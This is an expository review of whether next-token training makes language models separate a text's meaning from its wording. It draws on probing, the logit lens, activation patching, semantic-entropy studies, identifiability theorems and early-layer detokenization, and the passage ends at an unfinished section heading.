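# Next-token prediction and the separation of meaning from surface form in language models

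## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, penalising it only for giving a low probability to the piece the writer used. Researchers disagree about how this training affects the way a model represents meaning. Some argue that training a model to predict the exact word does nothing to make it store a text's meaning separately from its wording.

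Both "child" and "kid" fit the sentence "Entry is free for every ___ under twelve". Swapping one for the other preserves the content, which is the part of what the sentence conveys that stays the same under paraphrase or translation. The swap changes the surface form and the register, which is the level of formality and the social setting that a wording signals. A museum's printed terms would use "child", while a text message between friends would more likely use "kid". A language model has to give each word its own probability.

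A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or symbols. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers, as the blog post *interpreting GPT* describes. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it, so the hidden state is a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

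After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row per token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the step as a dot product: the score of token v, its logit, is h · w_v, where h is the last hidden state and w_v is the row for v. The model then exponentiates the logits and scales them so that they sum to one. For the two words in the example this gives

p(child) / p(kid) = exp( h · (w_child − w_kid) ).

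The odds between "child" and "kid" therefore depend only on the hidden state's component along one direction, the difference between the two rows. Changes to the hidden state at right angles to that direction do not affect the odds.

Next-token training adjusts all these numbers. If the next word in the text was "kid", the penalty falls as the probability of "kid" rises, and probability given to "child" does not reduce it. He et al. describe how each training example changes the unembedding. It pulls the row of the token that occurred toward the hidden state and pushes every other row away, including the row for "child", even though "child" would have meant the same.

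### Three claims

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, draw a conclusion from this about what models learn. A loss that counts "mother" as an error where the text had "mom" ends up, in their words, "biasing models toward surface form rather than underlying meaning". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, object in much the same way that standard training treats synonyms as mutually exclusive targets. Arguments of this kind tend to run three claims together:

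1. The loss contains no term that rewards separating meaning from form.
2. Producing exact tokens forces the last layers to recombine the two.
3. Trained models therefore do not separate them.

Readers can check Claim 1 by looking at the formula for the next-token loss, which has no term for separating meaning from surface form. Some other losses do have a separation term. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (John and Bahuleyan, 2018) trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and reconstructs it) with the stated aim of keeping style and content apart in that vector. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) describes related systems whose loss includes a penalty when the content vector holds information about style, or the style vector holds information about content.

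Claim 2 is also hard to dispute in its general form. "Kid" is one token with one score, and that score has to reflect both who gets in free and the sentence's register.

Claim 3 does not follow from claims 1 and 2, which can both be true while claim 3 is false. Suppose that the row for "child" is a + b and the row for "kid" is a − b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors representing "young person" and formality. If the last hidden state is 5a + 1b, the logit of "child" is 6 and that of "kid" is 4, so the odds favour "child" by about 7.4 to 1. If the state is 5a − 1b instead, the odds reverse, while the content component stays at 5. Meaning and register are separate in the hidden state even though no term in the loss explicitly separates them, and the model can still produce the exact token because the final matrix multiplication recombines them. In a real model the last few layers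 may do much more of this recombining, but the argument still holds as long as earlier layers keep the two separate.

A toy example with two words proves only that such a separation is possible. Real models at least have room for it. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most dimensions free for layers to store other information. Results from artificial languages are more mixed. In *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), networks trained only on single next tokens arranged their hidden states by shared underlying factors early in training. With enough capacity and further training, they came to arrange them by output token alone. Claim 3 was therefore false of those networks at first but later became true, at least in that setting.

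The closest thing to a direct argument for claim 3 is in Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). They reason that the beginning of a document and its continuation share an author's wording and style, so a model that predicts one from the other should use some of its hidden state to represent wording. They call this step heuristic because their theorem does not strictly cover next-token prediction, but they also test it. Using photographs with five captions each, they estimated how far the photographed scene, rather than the wording of a particular caption, accounts for the 32 leading directions of a text encoder. The fraction was 0.608 for an encoder trained on next-token prediction and 0.804 for one trained to give different captions of the same photograph similar vectors.

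That is decent evidence that next-token training, at this small scale, devotes more of the hidden state to wording. But it leaves claim 3 open, because the fraction measures how much of the hidden state wording takes up, which is little help in telling whether wording and content are mixed. A model can use many directions for wording and still keep them all separate from the directions that carry content.

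### Instruments

Four techniques supply most of the evidence on what hidden states contain.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's stored hidden states. To probe for register, they run formal and informal sentences through the model, save the hidden states at some layer, fit a weighted sum of each state's entries to predict the label, and test it on held-out sentences. High accuracy can mislead, because a probe may just memorise that "kid" is informal and "child" is not. The usual check is a control task, in which researchers assign random labels to word types and train a second probe on those labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. The control task matters a good deal for register, since much of register is a property of individual words.

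The logit lens applies the unembedding to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens that score highest. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the earliest intelligible guesses were often words of the right part of speech or register, and better guesses at the word itself came in later layers. This does not fit well with the simple view that a model fixes the meaning first and the wording last. Nostalgebraist also warns that hidden states probably hold information that no list of tokens will show. He et al. give an example from an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B, an open model. They took the hidden state after the words "The keys to the cabinet" and found that it favoured "is" under the checkpoint's own unembedding but "are" under the finished model's.

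Activation patching intervenes on a model's internal vectors rather than only reading them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on a destination prompt while overwriting selected vectors with the saved ones, and observes how the output changes. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the destination prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in vectors from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in vectors from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it stores the language of the prompt.

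Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter replaces a vector, or a whole layer's output, with zeros or with an average over many texts, and checks whether the model performs worse. A small effect is hard to interpret. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones and found that models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, although removing the first layer was catastrophic. Some of that robustness may come from redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components that take over a task when an experimenter disables the ones that normally perform it.

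### Four senses of "separated"

Claim 3 is that models do not separate meaning from form. "Separate" has at least four senses in this literature, and each requires different evidence.

In the weakest sense of separation, one probe recovers content from a hidden state and another recovers register. The evidence is that both probes clearly beat their control tasks. This standard is easy to meet. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a result from the probing literature that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property one could compute from the input. Even linear probes can succeed where nothing is separated. Suppose a model gives "child", "kid", "father" and "dad" four unrelated directions. A linear probe for register works perfectly by adding the directions for "kid" and "dad", and a linear probe for content works just as well by adding those for "child" and "kid", yet the model has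 no register component. A stricter test reveals this. If the register probe is trained only on "child" and "kid", it performs at chance on "father" and "dad".

In a factored representation, register and content can each be changed without changing the other, whereas in an entangled one, a change to register disturbs content. Showing that a representation is factored takes an intervention in which the source and destination prompts differ in content. If they share content, patching in the whole hidden state will appear to change only register even if the two are entangled, because there is no other content to bring across. A proper test inserts the supposed register part of the state from a formal sentence about a father into a casual sentence about a child. If the state is factored, the prediction moves from "kid" to "child". If it moves toward "father", content was transferred too. Changing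 the content while keeping the register should also work. The four-word model fails because starting from "dad" and moving along the register probe's direction raises "child" and "father" equally.

Another reason probe results alone cannot establish this second sense is that a model may hold information that its later layers never use. The controlled experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy even when the task does not need it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets correctly. A probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, but removing the directions it had found did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link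 from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The models are tiny, however, and further tests suggested that the attention mechanism does use the probed directions to some extent.

A vector can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that patching certain middle-layer vectors flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

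In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the next-token loss responds to small changes along directions that a probe has found for properties such as part of speech or noun category. After the first few dozen training steps of Pythia-1B, the loss responded more strongly along these directions than along those of matching control probes in about 90 percent of measurements. The loss's gradients therefore concentrate on directions that encode these properties, even though the loss is not defined in terms of them. The measurement does not show whether a change along those directions leaves everything else unchanged.

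**They lie in orthogonal subspaces.** This requires every direction that carries content to be at right angles to every direction that carries form. A researcher would have to find both subspaces, measure the angles between them, and compare those angles with chance, because two random directions in 1,600 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with a cosine typically about 0.025 in size. Orthogonality does not guarantee that content and form can be changed independently, because a later layer can combine the two subspaces, so the interventions are still necessary.

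A deeper difficulty with this sense is that, in an idealised setting, next-token training fixes the last hidden state only up to an invertible linear map, as Balestriero and LeCun show. If we stretch and shear all the hidden states and apply the compensating change to the unembedding, the angles change but every logit stays the same. In the toy example, a and b could be at 40 degrees with no effect on any prediction. If trained models do show right angles between content and form, the cause must lie in the architecture or the training procedure, because the loss does not depend on the angle.

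**The form has been discarded.** In its strongest sense, this means that the hidden state is the same for "child" and "kid", and for any other pair of paraphrases. Evidence for this would be both near-identical vectors across paraphrases and the failure of every reasonable probe for form. However, *Excess Separability* notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

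This sense also conflicts with the model's task when applied to a whole layer. Everything a model computes after a given layer depends on the hidden states at that layer, across the token positions so far. If all of those states had lost the register of the text, no later layer could recover it, and the model could only guess between "child" and "kid" from their overall frequency in that meaning. A model may well drop form at one position and use attention to retrieve it from another, but it cannot drop form at every position and still predict register from context. Claim 3 is therefore true of any competent model, and follows from claim 2 without any measurement, if it means that models do not discard form. But if it means that content and form cannot change independently, it needs evidence from inside trained models, which the argument from the loss does not supply.

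## What the training loss rewards and what it leaves open

The next-token loss can be rewritten to show a term for content, but it has no term for keeping content and form apart. If a model gives probability q to the token that came next, the cross-entropy loss on that token is −log q. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a token with probability one half has a loss of 1 bit and a token with probability one eighth has a loss of 3 bits. The average loss over a large body of text is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each token in each context. That lowest value is the entropy of the next token, H(token).

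Suppose the next word is "kid". The model's probability for it equals the probability of either word for a young person, times the probability of the casual word given that meaning:

q(kid) = q(young person) × q(casual given young person).

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the loss on "kid" is a loss for content plus a loss for form. Averaging over text gives the chain rule for entropy:

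H(token) = H(content) + H(form given content).

The rule holds when a token determines both its content and its form, and no two tokens share both. The second condition is always met if "form" covers everything about a token that its content leaves open. But a token often doesn't determine its content, since "the" determines very little and "bank" has two meanings. The same split still applies to a longer stretch of text, such as a sentence or an answer to a question, whose loss is the sum of its tokens' losses.

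### An example with four words

In one hypothetical context, only four words can come next. Writers mean a young person 80 percent of the time and a male parent the other 20 percent. They also write formally 80 percent of the time, whichever person they mean. Multiplying these probabilities gives the "independent" column below. The "correlated" column describes a different context, discussed later in the section.

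| Word | Content | Register | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | young person | formal | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| kid | young person | casual | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| father | male parent | formal | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| dad | male parent | casual | 0.04 | 0.4 |

A two-way choice at 0.8 to 0.2 has an entropy of 0.722 bits. When content and register are independent, each contributes that much, so H(token) is 1.444 bits and no model can reach a lower average loss.

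A model that predicts content correctly but ignores register would give "child" and "kid" 0.4 each and "father" and "dad" 0.1 each. Its content loss is still 0.722 bits, but its register loss is 1 bit because it treats the two registers as equally likely when they are not. Ignoring register therefore adds 0.278 bits to the loss. In this context, predicting register correctly but ignoring content adds the same amount.

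Ignoring one factor adds more to the loss than ignoring the other when the context reveals more about it. If register were 99 percent certain and content only 60 to 40, ignoring register would add 0.919 bits and ignoring content 0.029 bits, a ratio of about 32. After the words "The capital of France is", nearly all the added loss would come from ignoring content. So the complaint that next-token training biases models toward surface form holds in some contexts but not in others. Because the loss terms for the two factors add, a model with spare capacity lowers its loss by predicting both well, and it faces a trade-off only when capacity runs short.

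### How much of the loss is content

Ordinary text leaves considerable uncertainty about the next token to divide between the two terms. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) uses a figure of 3 to 5 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among 8 to 32 equally likely continuations.

Researchers who want to know how much of that uncertainty concerns meaning mostly work with whole answers, using a quantity called semantic entropy. It appeared in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a test for unreliable answers. They sample ten answers to a question from the same model and sort them into clusters. Two answers go into one cluster if each entails the other, given the question. The probability of a meaning c is then the sum of the probabilities of all the answers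 s that express it,

P(c | question) = Σ P(s | question), summed over the answers s in c,

and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums. Under the chain rule, the gap between the entropy over answers and the entropy over meanings is the part due to wording. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) proves that the entropy over groups of synonyms never exceeds the entropy over the symbols themselves. In its worked example, six symbols with an entropy of 2.471 bits express four meanings with an entropy of 1.971, which leaves half a bit for the choice between synonyms.

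In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 Chat 70B answered a question about refineries and power plants with several differently worded sentences, all placing them in the industrial sector of construction. Entropy over the exact strings was high enough to flag the answer as unreliable, but semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, was low. Across 30 combinations of model and task, they scored each measure by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over strings 0.691, where guessing scores 0.5. A sizeable part of the models' uncertainty was evidently about phrasing and had little to do with whether the answer was right. These scores cannot be converted into bits of training loss, because the method averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer.

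The result also depends on who or what decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues report that their own clustering separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" as the launch date of a television service, and so counted a difference in precision as a difference in meaning. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this comparison step is the main weakness of the approach. They gave standard entailment classifiers 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was only 0.29. When a classifier treats paraphrases as different in meaning, the share of entropy that comes from differences in content looks larger than it is. Hoche and colleagues trained a new comparison model on sampled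 correct and incorrect answers, and using it in existing methods improved performance in 120 of 126 settings.

Hoche and colleagues also compared answers using the language model's own hidden states. Contradictory answers with a shared ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", had an average similarity of 0.87. They attribute this to next-token training, which they think favours recent shared wording over the fact at issue. That may be part of the cause, but a general-purpose sentence encoder, built to compare texts, gave contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91 in a related test. Like Balestriero and LeCun's fraction, the similarity score reflects how much of the vector the wording takes up, and a small, clean component may still distinguish Paris from Madrid.

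*Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) measures the split between meaning and wording more directly, one clause at a time. The method produces a rephrasing of a narrative that keeps its meaning. A language model assigns a probability to each original clause twice, once given only the earlier clauses and once given the rephrasing as well. The rephrasing supplies the meaning, so the remaining surprise should come from the wording. Subtracting this from the total surprise without the rephrasing gives the information in the meaning. Across 20 narratives, meaning averaged about 20 bits per clause, roughly half of the total.

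That is the closest thing to a measurement of the two terms of the chain rule, and it is rough. The calculation assumes that each clause has exactly one meaning. It also counts some wording as meaning if the model picks up particular words from the rephrasing, and some meaning as wording if the rephrasing drops a detail.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) repeatedly divides texts into coherent chunks, producing a tree of spans for each text, and estimates an entropy rate from the trees. The estimates agree closely with language models' token-level entropy across several collections of text. This agreement does not show that wording contributes nothing to the entropy, because a tree of coherent spans describes how a text is organised rather than what survives paraphrase. The paper presents the agreement as evidence about one major component of uncertainty and does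 not claim a complete decomposition.

If the loss contains a content term, training should push the total probability of each meaning toward its true frequency, even though no training example is labeled for meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests something close to this. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where it puts about 70 percent of its probability on one meaning across all phrasings, that meaning is correct about 70 percent of the time. The paper examined models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Models trained only on next-token prediction were reliably calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence, but not when they used chain-of-thought. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated either. The paper's theory had predicted calibration only for the short and single-sentence answers.

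Content affects the loss across sentences as well. After "I have two cats", a writer is unlikely to continue "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. Predicting the next sentence well therefore takes some information about what the last one implies. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested whether entailment between two sentences x and y shows up in a model's probabilities. Their score is

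log p(x y) − log p(x end) − log p(y y) + log p(y end),

where "end" marks the end of the text. The score compares how likely y is after x with how likely y is after itself, which would be pure repetition. It distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs well above chance on standard datasets, and it generally did so better in models that predicted text better.

The theory behind the score assumes that writers avoid redundancy, so entailed continuations should be improbable. To the surprise of Merrill and colleagues, the models mostly gave entailed continuations higher probability than others. When the researchers searched ordinary text for sentences already entailed by the preceding five, they found rates between 0.24 and 1.88 percent, whereas they estimate a rate of about one in 100,000 for a writer who never repeats a point. Next-token training therefore rewards a model for tracking meaning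 to the extent that meaning influences what people write next. It also rewards matching their actual writing habits, including repetition.

### Rearrangements that leave the loss unchanged

The training loss does not determine how a model stores the two factors, because any internal change that preserves the final probabilities also preserves the loss. One such change is the shear from the previous section, which changes angles but not logits. The four words illustrate its effects.

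Give each word two numbers. Let m be +1 for a young person and −1 for a parent, and let r be +1 for formal and −1 for casual. A model can then produce the independent column of the table with logits of the form

logit = α·m + β·r,

with α and β both equal to 0.693, half the natural logarithm of 4. The four logits are 1.386, 0, 0 and −1.386, and they give the probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The simplest arrangement, as in the earlier toy example, puts content and register on perpendicular axes: the last hidden state is (α, β) and each word's unembedding row is (m, r).

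Now apply an invertible matrix to the hidden state, one that replaces the first entry with the sum of both. The state becomes (α + β, β). Applying the inverse matrix, transposed, to the rows turns them into (m, r − m). The dot product is

(α + β)·m + β·(r − m) = α·m + β·r,

exactly as before. But a change of content now moves the state along (1, 0) and a change of register moves it along (1, 1), so the two directions meet at 45 degrees.

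This matters when editing the state. Suppose a researcher tries to remove content and keep register by setting the state's component along the content direction to zero. In the original model the state becomes (0, 0.693), which leaves register at 80 percent formal and makes the two meanings equally likely, as intended. In the sheared model the state also becomes (0, 0.693), but there it gives "father" a probability of 0.64 and "child" 0.16. Register is still 80 percent formal, while content has flipped from 80 percent young person to 80 percent parent. The sheared model still separates the two factors, since adding a multiple of (1, 1) changes register alone, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that it entangles them. The edit fails because it assumes that the content and register directions are perpendicular, which the training loss does not require.

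Earlier layers have far more freedom, because the layers after them can undo nonlinear changes. Suppose a middle layer records the person in question and the register, each as +1 or −1. One network stores the pair (person, register). Another stores (person, person × register), and its next layer recovers register by multiplying the two entries. A transformer layer can do this with the small nonlinear network it includes, because the product of u and v equals |u + v| − 1 when each is +1 or −1. From that layer onward, the two networks can be identical, with the same predictions and therefore the same loss.

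The two networks differ, however, in their middle layers. In the second network, a formal context is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and a casual one is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line divides the formal states from the casual ones, so a linear probe for register does no better than chance. If an experimenter changes the first entry from +1 to −1 while holding the second fixed, "child" in a formal text turns into "dad" in a casual one. The second network's representation is therefore entangled, but its loss is no higher than the first network's. Whether training tends to avoid entangled representations depends on inductive bias, which a later section discusses.

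### When content and register depend on each other

The correlated column of the table describes a fragment of text that could come equally well from a school notice or a teenager's diary. The notice would probably say "child" and the diary "dad". Taken separately, a young person and a parent are equally likely, and so are formal and casual wording. A model that has learned only these frequencies gives each of the four words a probability of one quarter, so its loss is 2 bits, the same as if it had learned nothing. The true entropy is 1.722 bits. The difference of 0.278 bits comes entirely from the correlation between the two factors.

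Logits of the form α·m + β·r cannot capture that connection, because they always make content and register independent. The best such a model can do here is to set α and β to zero. It needs a term with the product:

logit = α·m + β·r + γ·m·r.

With γ at 0.693 and the other two at zero, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The hidden state now needs a coordinate for γ that belongs to neither factor. Raising that coordinate makes "child" more likely than "kid" and "dad" more likely than "father".

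With the product term, changing register also changes content. Raising β from 0 to 0.693 while γ stays at 0.693 makes the text more formal and raises the probability of a young person from 0.5 to 0.68. The final state is entangled by the previous section's standard, but it is also correct, because formal wording in this context is evidence for the school notice, which is about children. The loss therefore rewards additive logits where content and register are independent given the context, and penalises them otherwise. If an earlier line had begun "Dear parents", the source would be clear and most of the dependence would disappear.

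### What the theorems settle

The freedom to rearrange factors has a well-known general form in research on images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) consider data that arise from two or more hidden factors, such as the shape and position of an object. They prove that if the factors are statistically independent and have a continuous probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps make each new factor depend on every old one without changing the joint distribution.

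For example, if two independent normal variables have equal spread, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and normal, each a mix of the original two. Either pair could have generated the same pictures, so a learner trained only on the pictures cannot determine which pair did. A representation that separates the variables in one pair will mix those in the other.

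The theorem rules out a method that separates the true factors in arbitrary data without an inductive bias in the model and suitable structure in the data. Locatello and colleagues say that separation may still be possible in practice, but their experiments were discouraging. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to encourage separation. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-separated models without labels for the true factors.

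This result may not carry over to words as clearly as many citations of it suggest. Words are discrete and have no density, so the proof does not directly apply to them. The four words in the example can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by content, by register, or with "child" and "dad" in one pair and "kid" and "father" in the other. In the independent column, only content and register are independent of each other, so the frequencies alone identify the factors, up to their names. If both factors were even choices, all four words would have probability 0.25, any two of the divisions would be independent, and the frequencies would no longer identify the factors. The uneven frequencies of real text may therefore contain some information about which factors produced it, but this does not show that training uses that information.

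A second line of theory deals with next-token models directly. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, study models that compute their logits as dot products, as described in the previous section. They write f(x) for the last hidden state after context x and g(y) for the unembedding row of token y, and ask what two such models have in common if they give exactly the same probabilities everywhere. Earlier work had answered this for models of equal width that meet a diversity condition. The condition requires the hidden states, taken over all contexts, to span every dimension of the space, and the differences between unembedding rows to do so as well. Then the last hidden states of the two models satisfy

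f(x) = M · f̃(x)

for a single invertible matrix M, and the differences between rows are related by the inverse of M, transposed. The shear in the four-word example is one such matrix, and the theorem implies that nothing wilder can happen at the last layer.

Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that differ in width or fail the diversity condition. For these models, the linear relation holds only for the parts of the hidden states and rows that affect the dot product. The other parts can vary in any way, including nonlinearly, because they don't affect predictions.

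Some properties survive every rearrangement of this kind, including one related to register. Marconato and colleagues show that the difference between the rows for "child" and "kid" is parallel to the difference between those for "father" and "dad", within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the two pairs' log-odds are proportional in every context. In the independent example, both differences are (0, 2) before and after the shear. With the product term, they are (0, 2, 2) and (0, 2, −2), which are not parallel. Whether a model has a single register direction for these words at its output therefore depends only on its probabilities. An observer could check this without inspecting the model's internals, by testing whether the log-odds of "child" over "kid" are proportional to those of "father" over "dad" across contexts.

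The paper's title refers to a related result about questions that follow a text. Suppose a passage is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the hidden state after the question that determines the answer is a linear function, plus a constant, of the hidden state before the question. A linear probe on the passage alone can then recover the answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that, if the relevant directions all affect predictions, this property holds in every model with the same output distribution or in none of them. The language of a text is clearly part of its surface form, so for that factor at least, a linear probe may work at the last layer because of what the model predicts.

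These theorems compare models whose distributions are exactly equal, but the distributions of two trained models are at best close. The argument that training should produce equal distributions also assumes that the models have enough capacity to represent the true distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model of this form gives every sequence a nonzero probability, although some sequences never occur in real text, so it can fail to match the true distribution even in principle. Their results also require the two models to share a vocabulary.

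A stronger claim, that next-token training recovers the concepts behind a text, comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that a set of discrete hidden concepts generates both the context x and the next token y. Number the possible joint settings of all the concepts c₁, c₂ and so on. Their theorem gives the last hidden state as approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b,

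where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The last hidden state, in other words, is a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of the possible settings, given what the model has read.

Besides diversity, the approximation needs three conditions. First, the context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. Second, for a sufficiently varied set of tokens, changing the token must alter the probabilities of the concepts very little. Third, the log-probabilities of the concepts, given both context and token, must not differ much between those tokens. "Child" and "dad" violate the second condition because each reveals both content and register. The conclusion still holds in the four-word case because each word corresponds to one joint setting, so the logits are the log-probabilities of the settings up to a constant.

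The list inside the brackets has one entry for every combination of concepts, so the formula does not guarantee that each concept gets its own part of the hidden state. Twenty binary concepts give 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the 1,600 dimensions of the largest GPT-2, so A compresses the list heavily and no inverse can restore it. If content and register are independent given the context, the log-probability of each combination is the sum of a content part and a register part. The hidden state then splits into the same two parts, but it does not if content and register are correlated. Recovering concepts up to a linear map is therefore compatible with both columns of the table.

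Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. They took 27 pairs of texts that each differ in one binary concept and computed the difference between the last hidden states of each pair. Then they trained a linear classifier for each concept and compared every classifier with every difference. As the theory predicts, each classifier aligned much more closely with its own concept's difference than with the others. The test is fairly lenient, because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs that supplied the differences, and unrelated directions in a space of this size are nearly perpendicular anyway.

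Together, the results of Marconato and Liu rule out the idea that the last layer can represent information in any form. A model that stored register there as (person, person × register) could not predict the independent column, because the unembedding is a matrix and cannot multiply the two entries together.

The same reasoning puts almost no constraint on the middle layers. In both papers, f stands for the entire computation from the context to the last hidden state, and the theorems constrain only its result. The network that stores (person, register) halfway up and the one that stores (person, person × register) compute the same f, so neither theorem distinguishes them. Even at the last layer, plots of trained models' hidden states and unembeddings often show parallel directions that equal predictions alone do not guarantee. Marconato and colleagues suggest the architecture and the training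 algorithm, which are outside their theory, as possible causes. If middle layers keep content and form apart, the explanation must also involve something beyond the loss.

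## The first layers: from tokens to words

Tokenizers choose their pieces mainly by frequency, so common words stay whole and rarer ones are split at points that have little to do with their meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer can split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Although the next-token loss scores each piece separately, models combine the pieces into vectors for whole words, mostly in their early layers. Whether these vectors help separate meaning from wording depends on what information they keep.

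### Where the terms come from

The names for this process and its reverse come from *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 study by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They modified the feed-forward layer, the small nonlinear network inside each transformer layer, to make its individual neurons easier to interpret. They trained models with this change, then looked at the passages that activated each neuron most. Many early neurons responded to words that span several tokens. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending", which the tokenizer had split into "Trend" and "ing". They wrote that early layers "de-tokenize".

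Near the output they found neurons that do the opposite. One fires on the token "n" and raises the probability of "app", which helps the model write "nappies" as "n", "app" and "ies". Such a neuron acts as an extra entry in the output vocabulary, available only after the earlier tokens have appeared. They used the word "re-tokenize" for this.

The evidence was informal. Elhage and colleagues call the layout very preliminary. They picked their examples by browsing and made no systematic comparison with standard models. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, because a neuron that responds to one thing when highly active may respond to other things when less active.

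### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues think language models share four stages, the first of which is detokenization. They studied 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the deletion and swapping experiments on the four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, intervening at each depth in turn.

The models kept most of their accuracy overall, but the damage varied greatly by layer. In the middle of the network, swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that these layers can partly work in either order. Deleting or moving the first layer made every model spread probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

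Lad and colleagues infer from the first layer's importance that it works as an extension of the token embedding. This is reasonable, but the deletion test cannot establish it, since deleting the first layer would harm the model just as badly if that layer did any other preparation that later layers rely on. Their attention measurements bear more directly on detokenization. Heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 attends from the last token of a long word such as "refurbishments" to the word's earlier tokens, most strongly to the first. It shows no such pattern on tokens that do not form a word.

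They call the next stage feature engineering, in which middle layers build up information about meaning without determining the next token. As evidence, they trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The peak was only slightly above 60 percent in the models they plot, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The logit lens gave very uncertain predictions in these middle layers.

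From about the midpoint of the model, in a stage Lad and colleagues call prediction ensembling, the logit-lens predictions begin to approach the final ones. Neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens become common here, and their density peaks at roughly 85 percent of the model's depth. To test whether these neurons work together, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several of the neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's top guess.

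In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of specific tokens outnumber those that raise them. Lad and colleagues call this final stage residual sharpening and suggest that it removes features no longer needed for the prediction. When they ran a block of layers from the second half of a model twice, the final predictions became more confident. The section on the final layers covers later measurements of this stage.

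Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow a different path from the average. They also did not isolate what causes the differences between models. Their preprint called the stages a framework, but the abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), presents them as a hypothesis. "Hypothesis" seems the better word for the scheme as a whole, although other experiments now give detokenization itself much stronger support.

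### From pieces to a word-level vector

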